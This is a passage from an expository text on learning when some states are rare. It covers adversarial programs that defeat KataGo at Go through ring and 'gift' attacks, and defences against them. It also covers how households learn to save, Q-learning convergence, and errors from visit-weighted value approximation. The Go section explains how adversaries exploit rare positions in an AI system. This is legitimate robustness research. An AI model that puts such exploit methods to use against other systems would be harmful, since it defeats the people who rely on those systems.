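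Large, rare losses make the problem worse because they can mislead a learner in either direction. A learner that has not yet met a loss overestimates the heuristic, and one that meets a loss early may underestimate it permanently. Suppose the heuristic loses 100 in the rare state instead of 500. Its true mean is then 0.899, which is better than the careful policy's steady 0.8. But if the loss comes at the tenth decision, the heuristic's average falls to −9.1, and it would take 496 more decisions without a loss to bring the average back above 0.8. A learner that chooses by averages switches to the careful policy and never makes those decisions. About 40 per cent of learners will meet a loss early enough to abandon the better policy this way.

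### Go and opponents who choose the states

In a game, an opponent can deliberately change how often a policy visits each state. The best-documented case comes from the board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself, so it practised the positions that two copies of KataGo tend to reach.

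In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones. Later stages also increased KataGo's "visits", the amount of search it does before each move.

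The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing too soon, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the protected version and got a second adversary, which instead gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

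The second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games with ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a bad Go player, and even amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which normally makes a professional player practically unbeatable.

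A larger share of games reached positions that KataGo plays badly, though it played each position as it always had. David Wu, who develops KataGo, explains the weakness in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on these attacks. He writes that rings are too rare when KataGo plays itself for it to learn them well, and that what it learns about other large groups does not carry over sufficiently. This is an expert's diagnosis, not the result of an experiment that varied how often rings occurred, but it is consistent with the effect of adding such positions to the training.

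From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of the practice games in KataGo's training run started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. After further training against the new versions, however, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring. Wu, writing as lightvector on a Go forum in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, noted that most of an early improvement was in positions shortly before the capture. The learning had to "propagate backward" from there over successive networks, much as credit in the bucket brigade moves back one step per repetition.

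Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's practice games were against the latest adversary. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's network design. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

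| Defence | New attack | Visits by the defender | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
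| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained ring attack that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. By the end of the nine rounds, KataGo also beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But rings slightly different from those it had learned to handle could still defeat it, though a human would find them no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that any fixed attack is easy to defend against, but an attacker who adapts is not.

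In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. Wu points out that the pattern of stones is fairly common in ordinary games, where it is almost always harmless. It makes KataGo lose only when the moves come in a particular order and the repetition rule applies. A state can be rare even though each of its visible features is common, and someone who counted how often the pattern occurred in training would have had reason to think that KataGo had plenty of practice.

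KataGo remains extremely strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that experts would have counted even one win as a success, and Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently on those terms. A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion, said on a livestream that deliberately muddled play can beat the strongest programs even when they start nine stones ahead. This is a player's claim, not a test result, and was reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. KataGo has also released a transformer-based network, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that it misreads complicated fights less often. The vision transformer's losses to the ring attack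 are a reason to doubt that a new network design is enough to remove the weakness.

For someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, its average performance is still the right measure. Exploitability is a better measure when an opponent looks for weaknesses. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses it because tests against fixed opponents can favour brittle programs. It defines exploitability as the average, over all players, of how much each could gain by switching to the best possible reply while the others keep their policies. Researchers can compute this exactly in some small games but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible states. In Go, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

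The same weakness appears outside Go. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test in another two-player setting, where a program trained to exploit one frozen policy at a time. A policy trained in a single-player setting was easier to exploit than almost all the policies trained with two-player methods, but the program eventually won more than half of its games against every policy.

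## Learning to save: results from simulations and experiments

A person has only one lifetime in which to learn how much to save, whereas a Go program can play as many practice games as its developers can pay for. Yet economists usually assume that people save as if they had solved the dynamic programme. Milton Friedman defended this kind of assumption in *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953), arguing that people can learn roughly optimal behaviour by trial and error, without doing the mathematics.

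Almost fifty years later, Allen and Carroll pointed out in *Individual Learning About Consumption* (2001) that hardly anyone had checked whether this works for decisions whose effects build up over time. Saving is a severe test of the claim. In most economic models of learning, the learner immediately sees all the consequences of a choice. But a household that spends a little more this year has a little less money next year and for many years after, while its income also varies by chance. It enjoys the extra spending at once but would have to follow its accounts for decades to see how much less it had later as a result.

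### Spending everything in good times

Uhlig and Lettau applied their theory to a puzzle about transitory income, a temporary gain or loss such as a bonus or a few weeks without work. In the model that economists used until the late 1980s, a household spreads an unexpected gain over the rest of its life and spends less than 5% of it right away. Studies repeatedly found that actual households spent more than 20%.

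The learner in Uhlig and Lettau's example has two rules, as Evans and McGough (2018) explain in *Learning to Optimize*. One is the solution to the dynamic programme and applies in every state. The other is to spend all income, and it applies only when income is high. The learner can end up preferring the second rule even though the first is optimal.

The household with cash of 1 to 4 shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two rules. The first is the optimal policy, which spends everything when cash is 1 or 2 and saves 1 when cash is 3 or 4. The rival rule spends everything when cash is 3 or more. If the household always follows the optimal rule, it earns 5 a month on average, so that rule's strength is 50. When it tries the rival with cash of 3, it records 8 plus 0.9 times 50, or 53. With cash of 4, it records 54. Both totals are above 50, so after enough trials the household switches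 to the rival.

The strengths then settle at 44 for the rival and 36 for the optimal rule, and the average reward falls to 4, even though saving was the better choice in both states.

The switch also changes how spending responds to income. A household on the optimal policy spends 1 more, on average, in months when its income is 3 instead of 1, which is half of the extra income. After the switch, it spends all of the extra income.

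The original example is about as small as this one, with two possible levels of consumption and three of wealth. Allen and Carroll thought the work important but of little relevance to the more realistic problem they wanted to study. The example shows that learning can make people spend too much of a temporary gain, but it doesn't measure how much of households' actual behaviour comes from this effect. Uhlig and Lettau offered it only as a possible explanation.

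Households may also spend much of a temporary rise in income without making a mistake. Even the small household following the optimal policy spends half of such a rise, because it has little room to save and cannot borrow. The older economic model left out these limits and assumed either that people faced no uncertainty or that uncertainty didn't affect their spending. When computers became fast enough to solve more realistic versions, economists found that a household with uncertain income should often keep a buffer of savings worth a few weeks' or months' spending. Under some plausible assumptions, it should then spend 40 per cent or more of a temporary gain.

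A household that responds strongly to transitory income may therefore have learned badly or may be following the optimal plan, and we can't tell which from the size of its savings. According to Allen and Carroll, the median American household headed by someone under about 50 has savings outside its home worth a few weeks' to a few months' income, which is roughly the optimal amount in the newer models.

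If households do follow the optimal plan, how they found it still needs explaining. Allen and Carroll doubted that people have an innate sense for such problems, because even economists, who are better at mathematics than most people, didn't discover the value of a buffer until computers solved the problem for them. That left trial and error, as Friedman had suggested, as the natural explanation.

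### A simple rule that is hard to find

Allen and Carroll tested this explanation on a consumer whose yearly income is 0.7, 1 or 1.3, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The consumer can't borrow, earns no interest on savings, and has a discount factor of 0.95. Relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as spending rises, is 3, so halving the consumer's spending makes one more unit of it worth eight times as much.

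The optimal policy for this consumer is a curve for which no formula exists. Allen and Carroll replaced it with a rule that needs only two numbers:

spending = 1 + γ × (cash − target), or all the cash if that is less

Cash includes this year's income. The target is the amount of cash the consumer tries to have on hand, and γ determines how strongly spending responds to deviations from it. In the best version of the rule, the target is 1.243 and γ is 0.233. A consumer exactly on target spends 1, the average income, and carries over 0.243, or about three months' income. With cash of 1.7, the consumer spends about 1.11. With cash below about 0.93, the consumer spends all of it.

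Allen and Carroll measured the cost of the simple rule as the amount a consumer on the optimal policy would pay, once, to avoid switching to the rule permanently. They averaged this amount over levels of wealth, weighting each level by how often a consumer on the optimal policy has it. The average is 0.3 per cent of a year's income for the simple rule and 57 per cent for the rule "always spend everything".

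The best simple rule loses so little because it stays close to the optimal curve almost everywhere between the 5th and 95th percentiles of wealth. Near an optimum, the gains and losses from a slight change also nearly cancel, so small departures lose very little. Simulations by the economist Joachim Winter and his co-authors likewise found that simple saving rules lose relatively little over a life cycle.

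A good simple rule therefore exists, and the remaining question is whether someone could find it by experience. Allen and Carroll gave 1,000 simulated consumers a list of 400 rules, which combined 20 values of γ with 20 targets. Each consumer went through the following procedure:

1. Start with a given amount of savings and follow one rule for n years, adding up the discounted rewards.
2. Go back to the same starting savings and repeat, for a total of m trials.
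3. Average the m totals to get an estimate of the rule's value.
4. Do the same for the other 399 rules, and choose the rule with the highest estimate.

This procedure avoids good-state bias because every rule covers every level of wealth, every trial starts from the same savings, and the consumer judges a rule by everything that happens during its trial. It also makes learning easier than it would be in real life, where nobody can return to the same savings at will.

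Allen and Carroll counted a choice as a success if the chosen rule cost less than 0.05. Only 20 of the 400 rules were that good, so a random pick would succeed 5 per cent of the time. The table gives the success rates for consumers who start each trial with savings of two years' income.

| Years per trial | 1 trial per rule | 10 trials | 50 trials | 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 38% | 28% | 18% |
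| 20 | 27% | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| 50 | 32% | 62% | 75% | 85% |

The 85 per cent success rate in the last row takes 4 million years of experience, because the consumer has to test 400 rules in 200 trials each, and each trial lasts 50 years. The 75 per cent rate next to it takes a million years. Consumers who start with no savings do about as badly, with success rates of 86 and 68 per cent for the same amounts of experience.

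Luck is one reason learning takes so long. Suppose the small household starts with cash of 3 and compares one very long run of the saving policy with one of the spending policy. The policies' true values are 52.8 and 44, but luck with income typically moves the total from a single run by about 8, so the worse policy comes out ahead about one time in five.

To reduce the effect of luck, the household has to start again from the same cash several times and average the runs. Longer runs would not solve the problem, because later rewards count for less and less and cannot outweigh luck in the early years. The error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so telling apart two policies that are ten times closer in value takes about a hundred times as many runs. Among 400 rules, some of them nearly equal in value, a mediocre rule can easily come out on top by luck.

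Short trials cause a different problem, which explains why the success rate in the first row of the table falls from 38 to 18 per cent as the number of trials rises. With a discount factor of 0.95, more than half of the total weight falls on rewards after the first ten years. A ten-year trial leaves out those rewards and gives no value to savings left at the end, so it favours rules that run savings down. Luck partly offsets this bias when there are only a few trials, but with 200 trials the consumer more reliably picks the wrong rules, because they look best over ten years.

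A more efficient search would shorten the learning time, but it would still take far longer than a lifetime. Allen and Carroll estimated that a consumer comparing only four rules would need 50 trials of 50 years for each, or 10,000 years in all. If each period were a two-week pay period instead of a year, a million periods would still take about 38,000 years. They also argued that if a much faster way to learn from experience existed, some economist would probably have already used it to solve these models.

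### Correcting one year's mistake at a time

Howitt and Özak later proposed a much faster method for the same kind of consumer. Their learner also uses a linear spending rule with two numbers, but it keeps only one rule at a time and adjusts it every year.

The method relies on the Euler equation, which optimal spending satisfies whenever the borrowing limit doesn't bind. The equation requires the last unit spent this year to be worth as much as that unit is expected to be worth next year, after discounting. If it were worth more next year, the consumer should have saved it.

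Suppose a consumer with risk aversion of 3 spends 1.1 this year and, after a bad income draw, 0.8 next year. One more unit of spending is worth 0.75 in the first year (1 divided by 1.1 cubed) and 1.95 in the second, or 1.86 after discounting. The error is the difference, 1.11, which is positive because the consumer spent too much in the first year. The learner then adjusts the two numbers in the rule, using a running summary of past wealth to decide how much to change each.

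A single error can mislead, since even the optimal policy produces errors when income is unexpectedly high or low. But the learner gets a new error every year instead of waiting for the results of a 50-year trial, and each one indicates whether spending was too high or too low. The error also depends on how much cash the consumer carried over, unlike the strength of "spend otherwise" in the earlier example.

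Howitt and Özak ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of risk aversion and discounting, using Allen and Carroll's incomes and starting from random wealth and random rules. They measured each rule's loss as a percentage of equivalent consumption, the steady yearly spending the consumer would value as much as the uncertain spending the rule brings. At the start, almost no consumers had a rule that lost 0.5 per cent or less. After 250 years about 80 per cent did, and after 500 more than 90 per cent.

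A loss of 0.5 per cent is about as strict a standard as Allen and Carroll's cut-off of 0.05, even though the figure is a tenth of the size. Howitt and Özak calculate that, with Allen and Carroll's risk aversion and discount factor, it corresponds to a loss of at most about 5 per cent on the earlier measure. The new method is therefore thousands of times faster at roughly the same standard.

The results for the first 25 years are more relevant to actual people, who do not live for 500. Average and median losses fall to about 1 per cent in that time, but by the same conversion this could be about 10 per cent on Allen and Carroll's measure. This gives some support to Friedman's claim if "roughly optimal" allows for losses of that size.

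The speed also depends on what the learner already knows. The learner remembers only nine numbers and doesn't need to know how likely each income is, but does need to know:

- how much satisfaction each level of spending brings, and how quickly extra spending loses its appeal
- how much next year counts compared with this year
- the lowest and highest possible incomes, which the learner uses to reject some bad rules in advance
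- that a unit left unspent this year can be spent next year, and that its worth then is the right thing to compare with its worth now

The most important difference is that Howitt and Özak's learner starts with a condition that economists derive from the dynamic programme, whereas Lettau and Uhlig's learner had to discover the value of saving from past rewards. Howitt and Özak acknowledge that their method presumes some sophistication, and they tested it with part of that sophistication removed by replacing the running summary of past wealth with fixed numbers. Learning still worked, but some choices of those numbers made it ten to a hundred times slower.

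The results also depend on the distribution of income. In one variant, income falls to 0.1 in 5 per cent of years. Few linear rules do well in this variant, because a consumer who enters such a year without savings suffers a huge loss. Learning takes almost twice as long as with the other income distributions. Even then, Howitt and Özak had to count any loss below 3 per cent as good, because for some of the distributions they tried, no linear rule lost less than 0.5 per cent. Allen and Carroll's finding that a linear rule loses almost nothing therefore depends partly on their assumption that income never falls below 0.7.

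The results also depend on how long the learner remembers old errors. A learner that always gives recent errors the same weight adapts when incomes change, but its rule keeps changing. Its chance of having a rule that loses 0.5 per cent or less then levels off, in some cases far below the 90 per cent that a learner with a long memory reaches.

### Learning what an extra unit is worth

Evans and McGough developed a more general method, which can apply to problems other than saving. Their learner estimates shadow prices. The shadow price of something in the state, such as cash or a stock of machinery, is the value of having one more unit of it. In each period, the learner does the following:

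1. Use past data to forecast the next state and its shadow prices.
2. Choose the action for which a small change would gain as much today as it would lose tomorrow, at the forecast prices.
3. Work out what an extra unit is worth today, given that action and those forecasts.
4. Add the result to the data and update both forecasting models.

Like the Bellman equation, this method reduces an endless problem to two periods. Evans and McGough proved that it leads to the optimal policy in the long run under certain conditions. The next state must be a linear function of the present state and action, plus random shocks. The reward must be quadratic, so that the benefit of a small change varies linearly. The learner must be able to keep the state from growing without limit and must have a reason to do so. The state variables must also keep varying in different ways, because otherwise the learner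 can't tell their effects apart.

The learner has to know its own rewards and how its actions directly affect the next state, but it can learn from data how the state otherwise changes. The proof also requires the learner's first estimates to be reasonably close to the correct ones, and it relies on a device that stops later estimates from moving too far away. It doesn't put a limit on how long the learner will take to get close to the optimum.

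Evans and McGough's general proof assumes quadratic rewards and a linear structure, so it does not cover Allen and Carroll's consumer. With quadratic rewards, the best action is the same whether or not there are random shocks, so the consumer would have no reason to keep a buffer against bad years. A ban on borrowing also breaks the linear structure. Evans and McGough include examples outside these conditions, but the proof does not cover those either.

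Özak proved a result closer to the saving problem, allowing for both uncertain income and borrowing limits. He showed that under a class of learning methods that includes Howitt and Özak's, learners always converge to the same spending rule wherever they start. Learners restricted to linear rules converge to the best linear rule. Together, these proofs support a conditional version of Friedman's claim, that trial and error can lead to the optimum if the learner already knows how to compare a small gain today with a small loss tomorrow.

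### Learning from other people

People can also learn from each other's experience. Allen and Carroll noted that if one consumer needs a million years to find a good rule, a million consumers trying different rules collect about as much information in one year. They didn't model how people would share this information, but they mentioned some evidence that they do. People with an older sibling who has retired are more likely to have thought about and prepared for retirement, and personal finance books often recommend something like the optimal buffer.

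Yıldızoğlu, Sénégas and colleagues (2014), in *Learning the optimal buffer-stock consumption rule of Carroll*, simulated consumers who learned from their own results and consumers who imitated others. Neither group reliably learned to spend satisfactorily. Consumers did better when they formed expectations about the future and revised them as they went.

Howitt and Özak add that the imitators had a favourable start. If 20 of the 400 possible rules are good and 20 consumers each start with a random rule from the full set, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them has a good rule for the others to copy. That chance is lower in a larger set of rules where good ones are rarer.

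Howitt and Özak simulated consumers in circles of 25 to 200, where each could partly adopt the rule changes of one or both neighbours. Learning became much faster, even though the consumers made no attempt to find out which neighbours were doing well. For some settings, losses fell to 0.5 per cent in under 100 years. A likely reason is that neighbours have good and bad years at different times, so combining their changes averages out some of the luck.

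### Saving in the laboratory

In *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments*, Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009) studied how people learn to save by giving participants the same saving problem several times. Alexander Brown's thesis, *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (2008), reports that participants went through seven simulated lifetimes and earned money based on how well they spent and saved. The 36 participants in one condition learned only from their own results, while the 36 in the other could also look at what other people had done.

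In this setting, people should save early to protect themselves against bad income draws and to avoid getting used to a standard of living that later spending would have to match. Participants saved too little in the first lifetime. Those who learned alone took up to four lifetimes to save optimally, while those who saw other people's behaviour took one or two.

This is much faster than the million years that Allen and Carroll's consumers needed. The two problems differ, but the participants almost certainly did more than compare complete rules by their results. They had read instructions and could think ahead, which probably gave them some of the knowledge that Howitt and Özak build into their learner. People outside the laboratory have only one lifetime, so the findings that matter most for Friedman's claim are the mistakes participants made in their first lifetime and the evidence that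 other people's experience can shorten learning.

Brown, Chua and Camerer ran a second experiment to test whether temptation leads people to save too little. Thirsty participants earned sips of cola instead of money. Those who drank each sip as soon as they earned it overspent more than those who had to wait ten minutes. The researchers estimated that participants gave any later reward only 0.6 to 0.7 times the weight of an immediate one, in addition to ordinary discounting. Estimates from several studies of actual saving fall in the same range.

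The experiments found two causes of undersaving, limited understanding and impatience. They didn't test whether good-state bias caused the limited understanding. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the states in which participants could use each rule and see whether their preferences between the rules changed.

Duffy and Li (2016), in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, report less optimistic results. They varied how income changed over a simulated life and compared each participant's spending with the best choice given that person's savings at the time, which separates present mistakes from the effects of earlier ones. Under every income pattern, participants on average spent too much early in life and too little later.

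Participants differed in ways the average doesn't show. The model that fitted the data best had two types of participant, those who made the best choice given their savings and those who spent their income as it arrived. The second type behaves much like the learners in Uhlig and Lettau's example who settle on spending everything.

Even without good-state bias, a household might keep spending everything because the first few other rules it tries will usually be worse. In Howitt and Özak's simulations with Allen and Carroll's incomes, spending everything was nearly always better than a linear rule picked at random, even after the learner had ruled out some of the worst ones. The household may therefore go back to spending everything before it finds a better rule.

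## What solving the dynamic programme corrects

A household that keeps returning to a bad rule could stop searching if it knew the value of each action in each state, which the solution to the dynamic programme provides. Uhlig and Lettau say that correcting good-state bias requires this solution. Their reason is easiest to see in the example with two states and two rules.

### Comparing actions from the same state

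In that example, rule 1 earns 8 in good periods only, while rule 2 earns 10 in good periods and 0 in bad ones. A learner that averages past rewards compares the value of trying rule 1 in a good period, 53, with rule 2's overall strength, 50.

Solving the dynamic programme instead gives each state its own value, 55 for a good period and 45 for a bad one. In a good period, the comparison is therefore between 53 and 55. Both figures include the same amount for the future, so the choice depends only on the rewards of 8 and 10.

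The result is the same however often good periods occur:

| Share of good periods | Rule 1 in a good period | Rule 2 in a good period | Strength of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 19 | 10 |
| 50% | 53 | 55 | 50 |
| 90% | 89 | 91 | 90 |

Rule 2 leads by 2 in every row, and would still do so if a good period came once in a million periods. The dynamic programme chooses the best action for each state, however rare the state is. Frequency still affects the values, as it should, because an action that makes a bad state more likely is worth less.

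*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes another way to solve the problem that makes this explicit. The method minimises a weighted sum of the states' values, while requiring each state's value to be at least as high as the total for every action in that state. Any positive weights give the same answer. In the example, the values are 55 and 45 whether good periods get a weight of 0.99 or 0.01.

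The calculation also never lowers the value of one state to raise that of another. Ronald Howard proved in 1960 that changing a policy's action wherever a different first step would be better doesn't lower the policy's value in any state. Taking the new action once and then returning to the old policy is at least as good as following the old policy throughout, whatever the starting state. Taking the new actions twice before returning is therefore at least as good as taking them once, and so on. By contrast, when the averaging learner switches to rule 1, the value of a good period falls from 55 to 44 and that of a bad one from 45 to 36.

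One could try to correct the strengths directly by subtracting the value of the states in which each rule was tried. Rule 1's strength of 53 came from periods worth 55, so its adjusted score is −2. Rule 2's strength of 50 came from periods worth 50 on average, so its adjusted score is 0. These scores rank the rules correctly, but the amounts to subtract come from the value function, so one has to solve the dynamic programme to find them.

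The Bellman equation also averages over chance outcomes before it compares actions. Rawat describes the Decision Transformer, a newer type of program that doesn't use the equation. It learns which actions came before high total rewards and chooses those actions. In a simple gambling problem, it chose gambles over a safe action with a higher average reward. More data would not have helped, because the highest totals came from lucky gambles.

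### Reaching the solution by experience

Solving the Bellman equation directly requires the transition probabilities. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, can reach the same solution without them. The learner adjusts its estimates much as it would adjust strengths, but keeps a separate number, Q(s,a), for each action in each state:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[u + β × (highest Q in s') − Q(s,a)]

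Suppose the learner in the two-state example is stuck on rule 1, with strengths of 44 and 36, and starts Q-learning from there. It has an estimate of 44 for rule 1 in good periods and separate estimates of 36 for rule 2 in good and bad periods. When it tries rule 2 in a good period, it records 10 plus 0.9 times an average of 40, or 46. The zeros from bad periods no longer lower this estimate, so it rises towards 46 and overtakes rule 1's. The estimates eventually settle at 53 for rule 1, 55 for rule 2 in good periods and 45 for rule 2 in bad periods.

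Rawat gives a proof that Q-learning converges to the correct values if four conditions hold:

- there is a finite number of states and actions
- rewards stay within fixed limits
- the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often
- for each combination of state and action, the step sizes α add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number

The last condition lets the learner correct an error of any size while the effect of luck dies out. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet it, but a constant step of 1/10 doesn't, because luck would keep moving the estimates.

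Learning from single experiences is slow even in a tiny problem. Rawat tested Q-learning, which learns this way, and policy iteration, which uses the transition probabilities, on an engine-replacement problem with two states and two actions. The true values are about 5.34 and 4.31. After 50,000 steps, the larger of Q-learning's two errors was about 0.02 on average. Policy iteration found the values almost exactly after two rounds of policy changes.

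Rust notes that the demand for endless trials is difficult to meet while a learner is making real decisions, particularly if the process rarely visits some states. Random experimentation makes the learner try other actions, but it may do little to bring about a rare state. If a state occurs once in 1,000 steps and the learner tries the less favoured of two actions there one time in ten, it tries that action once in 10,000 steps, and a hundred trials take about a million steps.

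*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the number of steps Q-learning needs to get every estimate within a small error grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps spent on the least-tried combination of state and action. With four combinations tried equally often, 1/μ is 4. If one of them comes up only once in 10,000 steps, 1/μ is 10,000, and learning takes about 2,500 times as long. *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020) says this dependence on 1/μ cannot be improved in general.

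Kaelbling and colleagues call guarantees of eventual convergence "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", and point out that many users would rather have a learner that quickly reaches 99 per cent of the best performance. That preference is sensible if the missing 1 per cent is spread evenly, but the loss could also come entirely from one rare state in which the learner does the wrong thing every time.

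### Mistakes that survive an exact solution

An exact solution does not correct errors in how the problem was specified. Suppose that rule 2's reward of 10 in good periods leaves out damage worth 3, so that its true reward is 7. The solution still selects rule 2, which earns 3.5 a period, when rule 1 would earn 4. A learner with good-state bias would do better in this case, but only by accident.

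Rewards are also hard to determine. Rust cites evidence that casts doubt on whether people and firms maximise a sum of discounted rewards, as economists usually assume. Nor can we infer their rewards from their behaviour alone, because without strong further assumptions, infinitely many combinations of rewards, beliefs and discounting can explain what they do.

Good-state bias can return if the state omits something relevant. Suppose a manager can tell good periods from bad ones, uses rule 1 in good periods and rule 2 in bad ones, and records only the rule and the reward. An analyst who builds a dynamic programme from this log has a single state in which rule 1 earns 8 and rule 2 earns 0. The exact solution is to use rule 1 whenever possible, at a value of 80. The manager's policy is actually worth 40 on average, and always using rule 2 would be worth 50. Rust notes that adding past events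 to the state can often deal with such problems, but this requires that somebody recorded them.

Transition probabilities estimated from only a few visits cause trouble. Suppose a bus company has a worn engine. Keeping it earns 10 this month and replacing it earns 2. Next month is worth 100 if the bus is running and 40 if the engine has broken down. A new engine never breaks down in its first month. With a discount factor β of 0.9, replacing is worth 92 and keeping is worth 100 − 54p, where p is the chance that the worn engine breaks down, so keeping is better only if p is below about 0.15.

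Suppose the true value of p is 0.25, which makes keeping the engine worth 86.5, and the company has seen three such engines. There is a 42 per cent chance that none of them broke down. In that case the company estimates p as 0, values keeping at 100, and wrongly keeps the engine, which is worth 5.5 less than replacing it. If one or more broke down, the estimate is at least 0.33 and the company correctly replaces the engine. Three observations cannot produce an estimate between 0 and 0.33, although both the true probability and the cut-off lie in that range. Even with 30 observations, the company would choose wrongly about 10 per cent of the time.

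A prior can help. For a learner that initially considers every probability equally likely, Kaelbling and colleagues estimate p as (breakdowns + 1) / (observations + 2). After three engines without a breakdown, the estimate of p is 0.2, and the company correctly replaces the engine. It would also replace the engine if p were really 0.05, even though keeping it would then be worth 97.3.

The company could also include its uncertainty about p in the state, so that the solution accounts for what the company would learn by keeping another engine. Rust explains that this is usually too hard to compute. Most users instead solve the problem as if their latest estimates were correct, then solve it again when they get more data.

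The three engines also illustrate maximisation bias, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be too high. The company's estimate for keeping averages 86.5, which is correct. But the company values a worn engine at the higher of the two totals, which is 100 if it saw no breakdowns and 92 otherwise. This value averages 95.4, above the true value of 92, because overestimating keeping raises the maximum, while underestimating it leaves the maximum at 92.

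The bias grows with the number of actions. If ten actions are each worth 10 and every estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the highest estimate is 11 in all but about one case in 1,000. The Bellman equation then passes the excess back to earlier states. Estimates are usually noisiest for states with little data, so actions that lead to those states can look better than they are.

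In Q-learning, the bias disappears with unlimited trials but slows learning. Ordinary Q-learning needs roughly 1/(1−β) times as much data as the best possible methods, or about ten times as much when β is 0.9, and Rawat attributes this to the bias. Estimating the transition probabilities first and then solving the problem avoids the need for this extra data.

### Visit weighting returns with approximation

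So far, every state has had its own value. Programs for large problems instead use an approximator, such as a neural network or a simple formula, in which many states share the same adjustable numbers. The program then has to decide which errors matter most. The usual objective is to make this sum as small as possible:

value error = sum over s of [visit share of s × (estimated value of s − true value of s)²]

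The weights arise because a program that makes one adjustment per visit adjusts most often for the states it visits most. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that errors in these states therefore count for more than errors in rarely visited ones.

This can lead to the wrong action in a rare state even if the approximator could get every action right. Suppose a delivery company can use a careful method, worth 50 whatever the load, or a shortcut whose value depends on the load. Light and medium loads each make up 49.5 per cent of deliveries, and heavy loads make up 1 per cent. The value of the careful method is known, but the company's program has to estimate the shortcut's values with a straight line, so the change in estimated value from light to medium must equal the change from medium to heavy.

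| Load | True value of shortcut | Line fitted with visit weights | Line fitted with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 53 | 53.06 | 53.5 |
| Medium | 52 | 51.89 | 51 |
| Heavy | 48 | 50.72 | 48.5 |

The line fitted with visit weights is almost exactly right for 99 per cent of deliveries, but it puts the shortcut's value above 50 for heavy loads, where the careful method is better by 2. The line fitted with equal weights leads to the best choice for every load, but its visit-weighted error is more than seven times as large, so the program rejects it. Heavy loads would have to make up nearly 5 per cent of deliveries before the visit-weighted line led to the right choice for them.

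Equal weights do not always solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, Weaver and Baxter (1999) constructed a problem with two states, A and B, where the best policy heads for B as often as possible. The true values are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B, but the approximator always makes A's value exactly twice B's. The best fit is 1.76 for A and 0.88 for B, which wrongly ranks A above B. Any other positive weights would also rank A first. The approximator could have ranked B first with negative values, and the program started with such values, but learning moved it away from them because they were far from the true ones.

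Weaver and Baxter found the same conflict in backgammon. They had a neural network learn position values by observing games played by a fixed copy of itself, and tested it against a standard opponent as it learned. Its share of wins fell from 46 to 30 per cent. Its value error rose at first, but then fell by half while its play was still getting worse. In separate self-play runs, about half of the networks went through a similar dip before recovering.

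### From wrong values to wrong actions

An error in a value matters only if it changes an action. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) bounds the resulting loss in each state. If every estimated action value is within δ of its true value, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2δ at that step. The loss can reach 2δ only when the best action is underestimated by δ and the chosen one is overestimated by δ. In the two-state example, rule 2 leads by 55 to 53 in good periods, so errors below 1 cannot change the choice, and a wrong choice loses at most 2.

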